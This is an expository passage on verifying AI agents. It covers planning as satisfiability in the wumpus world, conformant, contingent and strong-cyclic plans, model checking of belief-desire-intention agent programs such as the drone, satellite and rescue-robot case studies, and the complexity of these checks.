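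The difficulty of listing everything that could prevent an action is called the qualification problem. The gold might be frozen to the floor or too slippery to hold, or the agent's arm might be stuck, and the list has no natural end. Brachman and Levesque write preconditions with "if and only if", so that a robot can pick up an object exactly when it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. Like the successor-state axiom, such a rule is correct only if the designer has thought of everything, which is much harder to believe for preconditions.

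Some preconditions are implicit in other rules. McIlraith (1997) points out in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* that constraints on which states are possible impose further preconditions on actions and also define indirect effects. For instance, a rule that the agent can hold only one object makes Grab impossible while it is holding something. An indirect effect of walking is that any gold the agent carries moves with it. If the designer's axiom for the gold's position lists only grabbing and releasing as causes of change, the knowledge base will entail that the gold stays behind.

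### Finding a plan by finding a model

Earlier researchers had treated planning as a matter of deduction or of specialised search. In 1992 Kautz and Selman suggested translating the problem into a propositional formula and testing whether it is satisfiable, as Rintanen (2021), in *Planning and SAT*, recounts. The program looks for a model, and the model contains the plan. For a plan with T steps, the formula is

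Start@0 ∧ Step(0) ∧ Step(1) ∧ … ∧ Step(T−1) ∧ Goal@T

where Step(t) describes everything that one action can do between step t and step t+1. The procedure is short.

1. Write down the value of every fluent at step 0.
2. For each step, add the preconditions, the successor-state axioms and the requirement that exactly one action takes place.
3. Add the goal for step T.
4. Run a satisfiability solver. If it finds a model, list the actions that are true in it, in order of their step numbers. If there is no model, increase T by one and start again, up to some limit.

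Rintanen states the underlying theorem that, for a single known start and actions with definite outcomes, the formula is satisfiable exactly when some sequence of T actions leads from the start to the goal. If the formula for T = 4 has no model, no four-step plan exists. Failing to find a plan within the step limit does not rule out a longer one.

The agent is in [2,1], facing east, and its goal is to be alive in [1,2]. Suppose for now that somebody has told it that the only pit is in [2,2]. The formulas for T = 0 to T = 4 have no models. For T = 5, the solver can return "turn left, turn left, forward, turn right, forward", which goes through [1,1].

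Kautz writes in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* that the 1992 proposal was a way to generate interesting problems for satisfiability solvers and did not look like a practical approach to planning. That changed in 1996, when Satplan, his and Selman's planner, proved competitive with other planners of the time.

Part of the speed came from letting several actions happen at the same step. Rintanen describes how this can go wrong with two actions, one that needs x and makes y false, and another that needs y and makes x false. If both happen at once, x and y both end up false, but no order of the two gives this result, because whichever action the agent does first makes the other impossible. Without extra sentences to exclude such pairs, a solver can return a "plan" that the agent cannot carry out one action at a time.

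### Success in one model and success in all of them

According to *SAT-based planning in complex domains* (Castellini, Giunchiglia and Tacchella, 2003), planning as satisfiability is very efficient for classical planning, where the initial state and the effects of all actions are completely specified. Under those conditions, a model in which the agent reaches the goal is enough to prove that the plan must succeed, because the axioms allow only one course of events once the initial state and the actions are fixed.

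The agent in the cave doesn't have a completely specified start, because its knowledge base leaves open whether there is a pit in [2,2], in [3,1] or in both. If the designer replaces Start@0 with this knowledge base, the solver now finds a model for T = 4. Its plan is "turn left, forward, turn left, forward", which takes the agent through [2,2].

The solver worked correctly. It was free to choose a value for every symbol that the formula left open, including P22, and it made P22 false just as it made Forward@1 true. The agent controls whether it walks forward but not where the pits are, and the formula does not distinguish the two.

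| Plan | Pits in [2,2] and [3,1] | Pit in [2,2] only | Pit in [3,1] only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through [2,2], four steps | dies | dies | succeeds |
| Through [1,1], five steps | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

For a fixed plan, the two claims correspond to two different queries.

- The plan can succeed if the knowledge base, the actions of the plan and the goal are satisfiable together.
- The plan must succeed if the knowledge base and the actions entail the goal, which means that the knowledge base, the actions and the *negated* goal are unsatisfiable together.

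A planner that increases T until it finds a model will stop at the route through [2,2] and never reach the safe one. A program can find the safe route by alternating between the two queries. It takes the four-step plan as a candidate and tests whether the goal is entailed. The test fails with a counterexample, a cave with a pit in [2,2], so the program excludes that plan and searches again. At five steps it finds the route through [1,1], which has no counterexample. *Planning with Partial Observability by SAT*, by Fadnis and Rintanen, mentions earlier planners that used separate solver calls to generate a plan and to verify it.

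Chapoutot and Mover reproduce a well-known agent program from Russell and Norvig's textbook that uses both notions. The program keeps one list of squares that the knowledge base proves safe and another of squares that it does not prove unsafe. The agent first plans routes to unvisited squares on the first list. If there are none, and it cannot plan a shot at the wumpus either, it turns to the second list, at a line with the comment "no choice but to take a risk". Once the agent runs that line, any certificate that it always stays alive no longer holds. The designers may still have been right to include the line, since an agent that never takes a risk has to leave some caves without the gold.

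### When the start is known

If the start is completely specified and every action has a definite outcome, a checker can verify a plan by simulating it. It tests each action's precondition and updates the fluents before moving to the next action, then tests the goal at the end. The plan validator VAL works this way.

Brachman and Levesque distinguish two tasks. The projection task is to find out whether a condition would be true after a sequence of actions. The legality task is to find out whether each action is possible when its turn comes. For a sequence of n actions, the legality task requires n entailment tests, one for each action's precondition in the situation that the earlier actions produce.

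One of their examples shows why a checker needs both. A robot picks up A, picks up B, drops B, repairs B and drops A. It follows that B is unbroken at the end, because repairing an object makes it whole and dropping A does not affect B. But their precondition for picking something up requires the robot to be holding nothing, and it is still holding A when it tries to pick up B. The answer to the projection query is correct, but if a single robot must perform all the actions, the plan fails at its second step.

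### When the start is unknown and the agent cannot sense

If the agent gets no information while it acts, its plan must be a single sequence of actions that works from every possible starting state. This is usually called a conformant plan. Giunchiglia notes in *Planning as Satisfiability* that such an agent may have no idea where it is.

A plan can still be certain to succeed when the starting position is unknown. Fadnis and Rintanen use a five-by-five grid in which a robot must reach the north-west corner from an unknown cell. They forbid moves into a wall. If such moves instead left the robot where it is, "north" four times followed by "west" four times would always work. The robot could start in any of the 25 cells. After one move north, only 20 are possible, because the robot can no longer be in the southernmost row. After four moves north, five are possible, and four moves west reduce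 these to the north-west corner, without the robot having sensed anything.

*Conditional planning*, a chapter of lecture notes, calls the set of states that the agent might be in its belief state, and plans of this kind search through belief states as classical plans search through states. Rintanen gives the corresponding formula, which extends propositional logic with "there is" and "for all":

∃ actions ∀ starts ∃ later states: Start@0 ⇒ (Step(0) ∧ … ∧ Step(T−1) ∧ Goal@T)

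Most of the meaning depends on the order of the first two quantifiers. Suppose again that the agent feels a breeze in its first square, and that exactly one of the two neighbouring squares has a pit. Each of the two possible caves has a safe first step, but no first step is safe in both. "For all starts there is a plan" is therefore true but useless to the agent, which has to choose before it knows which cave it is in.

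The formula also avoids an easy mistake in checking a given plan, which is to make the absence of a pit a precondition of walking: At21@t ∧ North@t ∧ Forward@t ⇒ ¬P22. Suppose a checker adds the actions of the four-step plan through [2,2] to premises that include this rule. At step 1 the agent is in [2,1], faces north and walks forward, so the premises entail ¬P22. This eliminates two of the three models, those with a pit in [2,2]. The agent survives in the remaining model, so the checker wrongly reports that the plan must succeed.

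Here the plan has been used as evidence for its own safety. Preconditions in this form are correct when a solver is searching for a plan, because they stop it from choosing impossible actions, but they are wrong as premises about a proposed plan. Rintanen's formula puts the steps and their preconditions to the right of the arrow, so a starting state from which some action is impossible refutes the plan instead of being excluded from the check. The legality task has the same effect. Before adding Forward@1, the checker tests whether the knowledge base and the earlier actions entail ¬P22, and they don't.

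### When the agent can sense on the way

If the agent can sense, its plan can be contingent, meaning that it branches on what the agent senses, such as whether there is a breeze. In the grid with forbidden walls, the robot goes north until it senses the north wall and then west until it senses the corner. The sequence of moves depends on where the robot starts, and a certificate has to cover every possible sequence.

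The check must also exclude plans with branches that the agent cannot follow. Take the instruction "if [2,2] has no pit, go through it; otherwise, go through [1,1]". In each of the three models this gets the agent to [1,2] alive, so a checker that only compares outcomes will approve it. But in [2,1] the agent cannot tell which model is the real one, so it doesn't know which branch to take. Fadnis and Rintanen rule out such plans by requiring the same action in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart using its current observations and memory.

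*Action representation and partially observable planning using epistemic logic*, by Herzig, Lang and Marquis, uses plans whose branches depend on what the agent knows instead of on what is true. An agent can always tell whether it knows that [2,2] has no pit, even when it cannot tell whether there is one. It can therefore carry out this plan: "If you know that [2,2] has no pit, go through it; otherwise, go through [1,1]." In this case, the plan always leads through [1,1].

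Herzig and colleagues also require the agent to know that it has reached the goal. They split a coin toss into a blind toss, which changes the world, and a look at the coin, which changes only what the agent knows. If the goal is heads, a blind toss may achieve it, but without looking, the agent has no reason to stop tossing. A specification can also require only knowledge, such as knowing which side is up.

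A complete contingent plan needs a branch for every observation that could occur, which is often too many to write out. In *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, Bonet and Geffner have the agent plan on favourable assumptions about readings it has not yet taken. The agent follows the plan until a reading contradicts an assumption that the rest of the plan depends on, then makes a new plan. In their tests, the method solved all 70 instances of a grid problem with deadly wumpuses, averaging only 2.39 plans per instance. It solved only 26 of 75 instances of a task in which the agent collects and delivers coloured balls.

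The guarantee in this scheme covers the procedure as a whole, not any single plan. Bonet and Geffner prove, for a restricted class of problems, that if the procedure stops, it stops in a goal state. It is certain to stop there if the space is also connected, which means roughly that no move cuts the agent off from states it may still need. A door that locks behind the agent would break this condition, as would a pit if the agent could enter a square before having any evidence about that square.

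### When actions can turn out in more than one way

Actions can also have uncertain results. *Conditional planning* gives the example of a robot that throws a basketball. Even the best-built robot will sometimes miss because of small differences in the ball and its hands, so the designer describes the throw as an action with two possible outcomes.

Suppose the cave floor is slippery, so Forward sometimes leaves the agent where it is. The five-step plan through [1,1], which was safe in all three models, can now kill the agent. The agent turns left twice to face west and tries to walk to [1,1]. If it slips, it stays in [2,1], turns right as planned to face north, and walks forward into [2,2].

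Cimatti and colleagues distinguished three claims that one can make about a plan whose actions have several outcomes.

- A weak plan reaches the goal on at least one run. The five-step plan is weak, because the agent may be lucky enough not to slip.
- A strong plan reaches the goal on every run, within a fixed number of steps.
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat actions without limit, but from every point on every run, some continuation leads to the goal.

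If the agent can see which square it is in, it has a strong cyclic plan for the slippery cave. It turns to face west and tries to walk until it is in [1,1], then turns right and tries to walk until it is in [1,2]. It never tries to walk while facing [2,2], so slipping only delays it. It has no strong plan, because for any number of attempts there is a run in which they all fail.

A program can find strong plans by working backwards from the goal. *Conditional planning* defines two operations for this. The weak preimage of a set of states contains every state from which an action can lead into the set. The strong preimage contains only states from which the action always leads into the set. If an action in state b may lead to a or to c, then b is in the weak preimage of {a} but not in the strong one. The program starts with the goal states, adds the strong preimages for all the actions and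 repeats this until it finds no new states. If the set then contains every possible starting state, a strong plan exists. In the slippery cave, the set never grows beyond the goal because the last step into [1,2] could fail on any attempt.

A strong cyclic plan is good enough only if repeated attempts eventually succeed. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of five failures in a row is at most 0.00032, and the chance of an unbroken run of failures approaches zero as the attempts continue. If the agent's wheel has come off, every attempt fails and the agent tries forever. The logic does not distinguish these cases because it represents only which outcomes are possible, so it treats an outcome that occurs once in a million attempts the same as one that occurs every second time.

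| What is uncertain | Kind of plan | What a checker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plain sequence | The one run from the known start is legal and ends in the goal |
| The start, without sensing | Conformant | The same sequence is legal and reaches the goal from every possible start |
| The start, with sensing | Contingent | The plan reaches the goal from every possible start, with the same action wherever the agent cannot tell the difference |
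| The outcomes of actions | Weak | Some run reaches the goal |
| The outcomes of actions | Strong | Every run reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps |
| The outcomes of actions | Strong cyclic | The goal stays within reach at every point of every run |

The uncertainties can also occur together. If an agent doesn't know where the pits are and the floor is slippery, it needs a plan that covers every combination of cave layout and slip.

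### What the proof leaves out

In Brachman and Levesque's example, the robot's last action is to drop A. The proof that B is unbroken does not depend on what happens to A. If A is fragile, the same knowledge base entails that A is broken at the end, and correcting the order of the steps so that the robot never holds two objects at once would not change this. A checker given only the query about B will correctly return a positive result.

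A solver can return a plan with such side effects unless the goal rules them out. Suppose a user asks for a plan with exactly six steps that gets the agent to [1,2] alive, on a floor that isn't slippery. The route through [1,1] takes five steps, and the formula requires an action at every step, so the plan needs one more action. The solver can use that step to shoot the arrow, which leaves the agent with nothing to use against the wumpus. If the user adds Arrow@6 to the goal, plans that shoot the arrow no longer qualify.

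A tester can find a side effect without guessing it in advance if the knowledge base has a fluent for it. The tester computes which fluents differ between the first step and the last in at least one model, then reads through the list. This works well for the broken object, but it doesn't help with changes that the knowledge base has no symbol for. For example, a query can't detect that the robot scratched the floor if no fluent describes the floor.

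A specification that forbids every change the goal doesn't mention is too strict, even for the cave. The agent starts out facing east and arrives in [1,2] facing north, so it would have to turn back at the end to satisfy the specification. A robot that has to open a door or use up some glue could not satisfy it at all. Somebody has to decide which changes matter and write them down, and the certificate will cover only those changes.

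The goal formula also applies only to the last step. A robot that must stay out of a certain room can pass through it at step 3 and still meet a goal about step 5. To rule this out, the specification must include the sentence "the robot is not in that room" for every step from 0 to T. This makes the conjunction longer when the plan has a known length, but an agent program that keeps choosing new actions for as long as it runs has no last step, so the conjunction would never end.

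## Checking every run of an agent program

A proof about one plan assumes that the agent carries out that plan and nothing else, but most agents choose new plans as they act. The agent in the cave may start on the route through [1,1], smell the wumpus after two steps, switch to a plan for shooting it, and then resume the route from another square. The proof about the route does not cover this run, even if the shooting plan has its own proof. When an agent alternates between two plans, one can also destroy something the other needs. A checker therefore has to examine every run that the program choosing the plans could produce.

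### How a belief-desire-intention program chooses

A belief-desire-intention program computes an agent's choices from its beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent holds true about itself and its surroundings, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, together with the plans it has adopted for them. The programmer also supplies plan rules. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives a simple example of such a rule.

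- Trigger: the agent has the goal of eating.
- Condition: it believes that it has money and that it has no food.
- Body: adopt the goal of going to the shop, buy food, adopt the goal of going home, eat, and add the belief "eaten".

The agent gains the belief "eaten" because it has reached the end of the plan, not because a sensor has detected a meal. If the food fell on the floor, the agent would still believe it had eaten.

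The program runs in a cycle.

1. Perceive: read the sensors and any messages from other agents.
2. Update beliefs: add what is new and delete what the sensors no longer report. Each change is an event that can trigger a rule.
3. Select a plan rule: take an event, find the rules whose trigger matches it and whose condition follows from the beliefs, and adopt one of them.
4. Act: pick an intention and carry out the next step of its plan.

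Interpreters for these languages often take one step from each intention in turn, so an agent with two intentions alternates between them.

### From the program to a transition system

In the transition system for such a program, a state records everything that affects what can happen next: the agent's beliefs, the events still waiting, the intentions and how far each has progressed, and the condition of the environment. A step is one operation of the cycle. A state may have several possible next steps, because the agent could continue with either of two intentions or because sensor readings could differ.

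The search for a run that breaks the formula works roughly as follows.

1. The checker negates the formula and builds an automaton from it. This is a small machine that reads a run state by state and accepts exactly the runs that break the original formula.
2. It starts the program and the automaton together.
3. In each state it follows one possible step and remembers the others.
4. When it reaches a combination of program state and automaton state that it has already explored, or a state with no further steps, it returns to the most recent untried step.
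5. If it finds a run that the automaton accepts, it stops and prints that run as a counterexample.

If the checker tries every possible step without finding a run that violates the formula, every run satisfies it. The search is guaranteed to finish only if the number of states is finite.

### A drone that blocks itself

*CAN-verify* (Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that carries out this kind of check on programs in Can, a belief-desire-intention language. In one example, a drone analyses dust and takes photographs, for instance after a volcanic eruption. It initially believes that its working memory is free (ram_free) and that its storage is free (storage_free). The event "sensing" triggers a rule that starts a dust task and a photo task in parallel. Each task has a single plan, which the drone can adopt only if it believes that its working memory and storage are both free.

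| Task | Action | Needs | Effect on the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | collect_dust | ram_free | removes ram_free |
| Dust | analyse | nothing | none |
| Dust | send_back | storage_free | adds ram_free and storage_free |
| Photo | focus_camera | nothing | none |
| Photo | save_shots | storage_free | removes storage_free |
| Photo | zip_shots | ram_free | adds ram_free and storage_free |

Each plan succeeds when simulated on its own. But the drone can adopt both plans at the start, since both conditions are true then. From that point, a state consists of how many actions of each task the drone has completed and what it believes about its memory. The table shows which memory is free in each of the 16 states.

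| | No photo actions done | One done | Two done | Three done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dust actions done | both | both | RAM | both |
| One done | storage | storage | neither | storage |
| Two done | storage | storage | neither | storage |
| Three done | both | both | RAM | both |

The property to check is that the drone always completes its sensing successfully. Xu and colleagues' tool has a built-in formula for this:

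A [ F ("no_failure" & X ("empty_intention")) ]

A means "on every run", F means "eventually" and X means "in the next state". The formula requires every run to reach a point where nothing has failed and the agent is about to have no intentions left. This run breaks it:

1. collect_dust uses up the working memory.
2. focus_camera changes no beliefs.
3. save_shots fills the storage.
4. analyse changes no beliefs.

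The drone has now completed two actions of each task. Neither task can continue, because sending back the dust results requires the storage that the photographs occupy, and compressing the photographs requires the working memory that the dust data occupy.

Two tasks with three actions each can interleave in 20 ways, and only five of them work. In four, the drone sends back the dust results before it saves any photographs, and in the fifth it finishes the photographs before it collects dust. The formula with E ("on some run") in place of A is therefore true. A tester who saw one of the five good runs might conclude that the program was correct. Xu and colleagues report that the tool's syntax and type checks found no errors, while model checking showed that sensing can fail. When the program runs the two tasks one after the other instead of in parallel, the formula with A is true.

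The tool also accepts requirements in English with a fixed wording. For an agent that drives to a conference, one such requirement is "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds". The driving action is described as adding this belief, and the tool records that outcome without any actual driving. A positive result therefore means that the agent will believe it has arrived.

### From translating programs to running them in the checker

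Early work on such programs relied on translation. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (2006), Bordini, Fisher and colleagues automatically translated programs in AgentSpeak, another belief-desire-intention language, into either Promela or Java. Both languages already had model checkers, Spin for Promela and Java PathFinder for Java.

In the Promela version, the user has to set in advance the maximum number of beliefs, waiting events, adopted plans and unread messages an agent can have. If an agent exceeds its limit on adopted plans, for example, the verification stops with an error, so a limit that is too low can't leave part of the program's behaviour unchecked without the user noticing.

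Formulas about beliefs and intentions also need translating, because neither checker has any notion of them. Bordini and colleagues define them by the contents of the stores:

- An agent believes φ if φ is in its belief base, and believes ¬φ if φ is not there.
- It intends φ if φ is a goal for which it has adopted a plan, including a plan that it has suspended while it looks for a way to reach a subgoal.
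- It desires φ if it intends φ or if φ is a new goal among its waiting events.

The case study has two robots on a five-by-five grid. Robot r1 searches for garbage and carries it to r2, which burns it. One of the six properties checked was that whenever r1 believes there is garbage in its square, there will eventually be garbage in r2's square. The checkers found a counterexample. Robot r1 drops the last piece next to r2, which burns it immediately. For a moment r1 still believes there is garbage in its own square, but there will never be garbage in r2's square again. The property failed because it did not allow for an outdated belief, although the robots had done their job.

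Both checkers confirmed the other five properties, but Spin was much faster. For one property, Spin explored 333,413 states in about 66 seconds, while Java PathFinder took 18 hours and 49 minutes to explore 236,946. Java PathFinder works on compiled Java code instead of a simplified description, which makes it slower, and Bordini and colleagues note that they used an old version of it.

Researchers then moved towards the slower checker anyway. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) explain in *Model checking agent programming languages* that the earlier method needed a new hand-made encoding for every agent language, which was tedious and error-prone. They built a Java toolkit for writing interpreters, the programs that execute an agent's rules, and extended Java PathFinder to run these interpreters. The resulting checker, Agent Java PathFinder, explores what the interpreter does with the agent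 program, so nobody has to translate the program first.

This removes one source of error, but an interpreter may still not follow the definition of its language, and the 2011 paper explicitly leaves the verification of interpreters aside. Xu and colleagues give the example of the interpreter for Gwendolen, a language that Agent Java PathFinder supports. It always selects the first applicable plan, whereas the definitions of such languages usually allow any applicable plan. A certificate from this interpreter might not hold for another that selects the second plan. Xu and colleagues' own tool goes back to translation and explores every choice allowed by the definition of Can. Its certificates should cover any interpreter that follows the definition, while those from Agent Java PathFinder seem more useful to someone who will deploy the interpreter that the checker ran.

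### A language for beliefs, goals and intentions

Agent Java PathFinder has a property language with five operators for the agent and its environment. In each, f is one plain fact or action and a is an agent's name.

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B_a f | f follows from a's beliefs, according to the reasoning procedure of a's programming language |
| G_a f | f is one of a's goals |
| I_a f | f is one of a's goals, and a has selected a plan for it |
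| A_a f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and a performed it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that is true in the environment |

Users combine these with the logical connectives and with temporal operators, including □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". A formula must hold on every run.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used the language for two rescue robots in a collapsed building. Robot s searches for survivors and robot l lifts rubble. The checker confirmed these two properties, among others:

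- □(B_s can_leave ⇒ (B_s found ∨ B_s area_empty)). Whenever the searcher believes it can leave, it believes that it has found a human or that the area is empty.
- B_l human(x,y) ⇒ ◇(I_l free(human) ∨ B_l free(human)). If the lifter believes there is a human at (x,y), it will eventually intend to free the human or believe that the human is free.

The operator B covers only what the agent's own procedure derives, as in Konolige's account of belief, rather than everything the agent's beliefs entail. The details of that procedure can matter a great deal. The searcher's rule is to believe the area is empty if its map has no square that it does not believe to be empty. A blank map has no squares, so a robot that had failed to load its map would believe at once that the area was empty and could leave immediately without breaking the first property.

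### Never choosing what it believes unsafe

Nobody can write down an exact transition system for a collapsed building or a motorway. Dennis and colleagues therefore conclude that a checker should try to prove □B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening) instead of □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens), and ◇B good (the agent eventually believes that something good has happened) instead of ◇good. They consider it most important to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

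They and Fisher, Dennis and Webster give several reasons.

- A detailed description of the environment contains many assumptions, and most of them sit deep in program code where users will not see them.
- Engineers already have good methods for analysing the continuous parts of a system, such as steering a satellite along a path. The checker can concentrate on the discrete choices and combine its results with theirs.
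- The safety case for an aircraft usually takes for granted that the pilot will try to keep it safe. When a program makes the choices, a checker can test this assumption.
- The property separates an agent that causes harm because it was misinformed from one that caused it knowingly.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster express the general principle as B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ, which means that if the agent believes achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ. Agent Java PathFinder can't check this formula because its operator B applies only to single facts, not to an "if" sentence about the future. The user has to check particular cases instead, such as □(A_car accelerate ⇒ B_car safe), which means that the car accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

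This formula is stricter than the slogan. An agent that enters a square it has proved neither safe nor deadly complies with the slogan, but it would violate a rule to choose only what it *believes to be safe*. Dennis and colleagues do not always distinguish the two. They explain □B¬bad as meaning that the agent never believes something bad happens, which is also true of an agent with no opinion. Bordini and colleagues' definition of belief includes the closed-world assumption, so an agent that has stored nothing about pits counts as believing that there are none. Anyone relying on such a certificate should therefore check that the agent needs evidence to believe something is "safe".

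To make the result independent of the environment, Dennis and colleagues leave the incoming beliefs unrestricted. They read the agent's code to find out which percepts and messages it can receive. Whenever the agent requests input, a small program supplies a random selection of these, and the checker explores every possible selection. A real environment produces only some of the resulting input sequences, so a property that holds for all of them also holds in that environment, provided that the list of inputs is complete. The check on the car included the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken sensor could report this.

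### What the case studies checked

The satellite software in the second case study is the most realistic test, because its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. Each satellite has to move to its place in a formation and switch to another fuel line if one breaks. The software had been through simulation and trials on physical test equipment, but the checker still found situations that its rules did not cover. In one, the satellite has already abandoned its manoeuvre when it receives a report that another thruster has broken. The programmers added plans for these cases.

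The checks ran on a laptop, and some of the results are below. The first three concern a single satellite, and the rest concern the agent that leads four satellites.

| Property, in words | What could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | Whether a plan arrives and whether the satellite gets close; no thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
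| It eventually believes this, or believes that a thruster is broken | The same, and any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It eventually believes it is holding the position, despite a broken thruster | The same, but only thruster x can break | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The leader eventually believes the satellites are in a line | Replies from four satellites | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
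| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line | Replies from four satellites | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The number of states does not predict well how long a check takes. The fourth check took more than twice as long as the third, though it had fewer than half as many states, because some agent programs need a lot of reasoning to get from one state to the next.

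All these results depend on conditions in the formula. The first assumes that every request for a plan eventually produces one, and that the satellite eventually believes it is in position after carrying out a plan. A run in which no plan ever arrives violates this assumption, so it satisfies the formula even though the satellite never moves.

The checks also restricted the inputs more than the method is meant to, because the number of combinations grew too quickly. The third result covers only failures of thruster x. The leader's results exclude corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. In all the satellite checks, new information could arrive only when the agent acted, so these checks do not cover a thruster that breaks while the agent is still deciding what to do. Dennis and colleagues list the inputs next to each result, so readers can easily see these limits.

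A reader also has to compare the formula with its description in words. One property is supposed to show that the leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. As printed, the formula is

□B_leader position(ag1, left) ⇒ ¬(B_leader position(ag1, middle) ∧ B_leader position(ag1, right))

The "and" in the brackets should be an "or". A leader that believes it has sent satellite ag1 to both the left and the middle satisfies this formula, because the formula only rules out believing it has sent ag1 to all three positions. The checker explored 1,563 states in just under 11 minutes to confirm the formula, but the state count and running time could not have revealed the mistake.

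### When a belief is false

In the third case study, other researchers had already proved that cars will not collide if they obey a certain formula for the safe distance. Dennis and colleagues added an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and, in a second version, to overtake. They showed that the agent still accelerates or changes lane only if it believes this is safe. The proof assumes that the belief is correct. If a sensor overestimates the distance to the next car, the agent wrongly believes it is safe to accelerate and may cause a crash, even though every formula the checker confirmed is still true.

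The rescue robots show what it takes to get from beliefs to facts. The checker proved, for a grid of three by three squares, that if the searcher never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that it will actually find the human, Dennis and colleagues had to add three premises:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the same square as the human.
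- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The human stays in one place.

From these premises, an automated prover derived that the robot eventually finds the human. The proof fails without the third, because the human could move to a square the robot has already searched. The model checker cannot establish any of the three premises, and the first is doubtful for a survivor buried under rubble.

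Sometimes a checker can show only that the agent will try to achieve its goal. Fisher, Dennis and Webster discuss a satellite that should stay on its path. No program can guarantee this, since venting from a broken fuel line may push the satellite away. They verified □(B ¬on_path ⇒ ◇I on_path), which means that whenever the satellite believes it has left the path, it eventually intends to return. Whether the satellite notices that it has left the path depends on its sensors.

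The paper defends this limit by comparing the agent with a person, whom we regard as acting safely if they consider all the information they have and make the safest choice they can. The comparison seems fair as long as the agent does look at its information. A program with no rule that produces the belief "unsafe" can never choose something it believes unsafe, so it would pass the check while ignoring every warning. A tester can detect this by also checking □¬B unsafe, "the agent never believes it is unsafe", with the warnings among the possible inputs. The checker should reject this formula and produce a run in which the agent recognises a danger. If it confirms the formula instead, the original certificate is no evidence that the agent chooses safely.

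### Checking what an agent knows

Unlike a belief in an agent's store, knowledge in Halpern and Vardi's sense cannot be false. What an agent knows is true in every state that it cannot tell apart from the actual one, including the actual state. The property language of Agent Java PathFinder has no operator for knowledge, although Dennis and colleagues hoped to add one. Some other checkers have one, including MCMAS, which is designed for systems with several agents.

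The trains that share a tunnel make a good example for such a checker. Suppose there are two trains, the signal turns red when one enters the tunnel and green when it leaves, and each train can observe only whether it is itself away, waiting or in the tunnel. The system then has eight reachable states, four with an empty tunnel and four with one train in it. With K_1 for "train 1 knows that", a user can check

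□(tunnel_1 ⇒ K_1 ¬tunnel_2)

which means that whenever train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not. To evaluate the part with K_1, the checker collects all the reachable states in which train 1 is in the tunnel. There are two, one with train 2 away and one with train 2 waiting. Train 2 is outside the tunnel in both, so the formula is true. Train 1 does not know whether train 2 is waiting, because the two states differ on that.

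While train 1 is waiting, it cannot tell three states apart, and train 2 is in the tunnel in one of them. Train 1 therefore doesn't know whether the tunnel is free. If it could also see the signal, a red light would rule out the other two states, and train 1 would know that the tunnel was occupied.

Suppose the signal sometimes gets stuck on green. Both trains can then be in the tunnel at once, and this state looks the same to train 1 as the other two. The formula becomes false, and train 1 no longer knows that it is alone, even on runs where the signal works. But if the designer leaves this fault out of the transition system, the checker will still report that train 1 knows the tunnel is otherwise empty, even though train 2 could be coming the other way.

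## What the checks cost and what the cheaper ones give up

The full four-by-four cave has 64 symbols. TT-ENTAILS would have to check 2⁶⁴ models, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, to answer a single query about it. At a billion models a second, that would take about 585 years. Planning formulas are larger. A plan with 30 steps, 20 fluents and six actions needs 20 symbols for each of 31 moments and six for each of 30 steps, or 800 symbols in total. The number of models is then 2⁸⁰⁰, which has 241 digits.

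These counts are a poor guide to how long a check takes. Engineers compiled the schematic of Deep Space One, a spacecraft launched in 1998, into a satisfiability problem with 7,000 variables so that onboard software could diagnose and repair faults, as Zettlemoyer recounts in *Logic in AI*. Some methods skip almost all the models and still give the exact answer. Others are fast because they check a weaker condition, so their certificates guarantee less.

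### How hard each check can get

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, in the worst case. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square, while exponential time can double with each added symbol.

| Check | Worst case | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional entailment | co-NP-complete | Every known method takes exponential time on some inputs |
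| Entailment from Horn rules | Linear time | Twice as many rules take about twice as long |
| First-order entailment | Semidecidable | A "yes" comes eventually, but a "no" may never come |
| Simulating a given plan from a known start | Polynomial time | One pass through the steps is enough |
| Checking a given plan over all possible starts | co-NP-complete | As hard as propositional entailment |
| Finding a plan from a known start | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory is enough, but the time may be exponential |
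| Finding a conformant plan | EXPSPACE-complete | Even the memory may grow exponentially |
| Finding a contingent plan when actions have several outcomes | 2-EXPTIME-complete | The time may grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ |
| Checking a CTL formula | Size of system × size of formula | Manageable if the system fits in memory |
| Checking an LTL formula | Size of system × 2 to the power of the formula's size | Manageable if the formula is also short |

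The first two results come from Zettlemoyer's slides. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, which for entailment is a counterexample. A "yes" answer means that no model is a counterexample, and the proof of that may be far longer. "Complete" means that no problem in the class is harder, so a polynomial-time method for entailment would provide one for all the others. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

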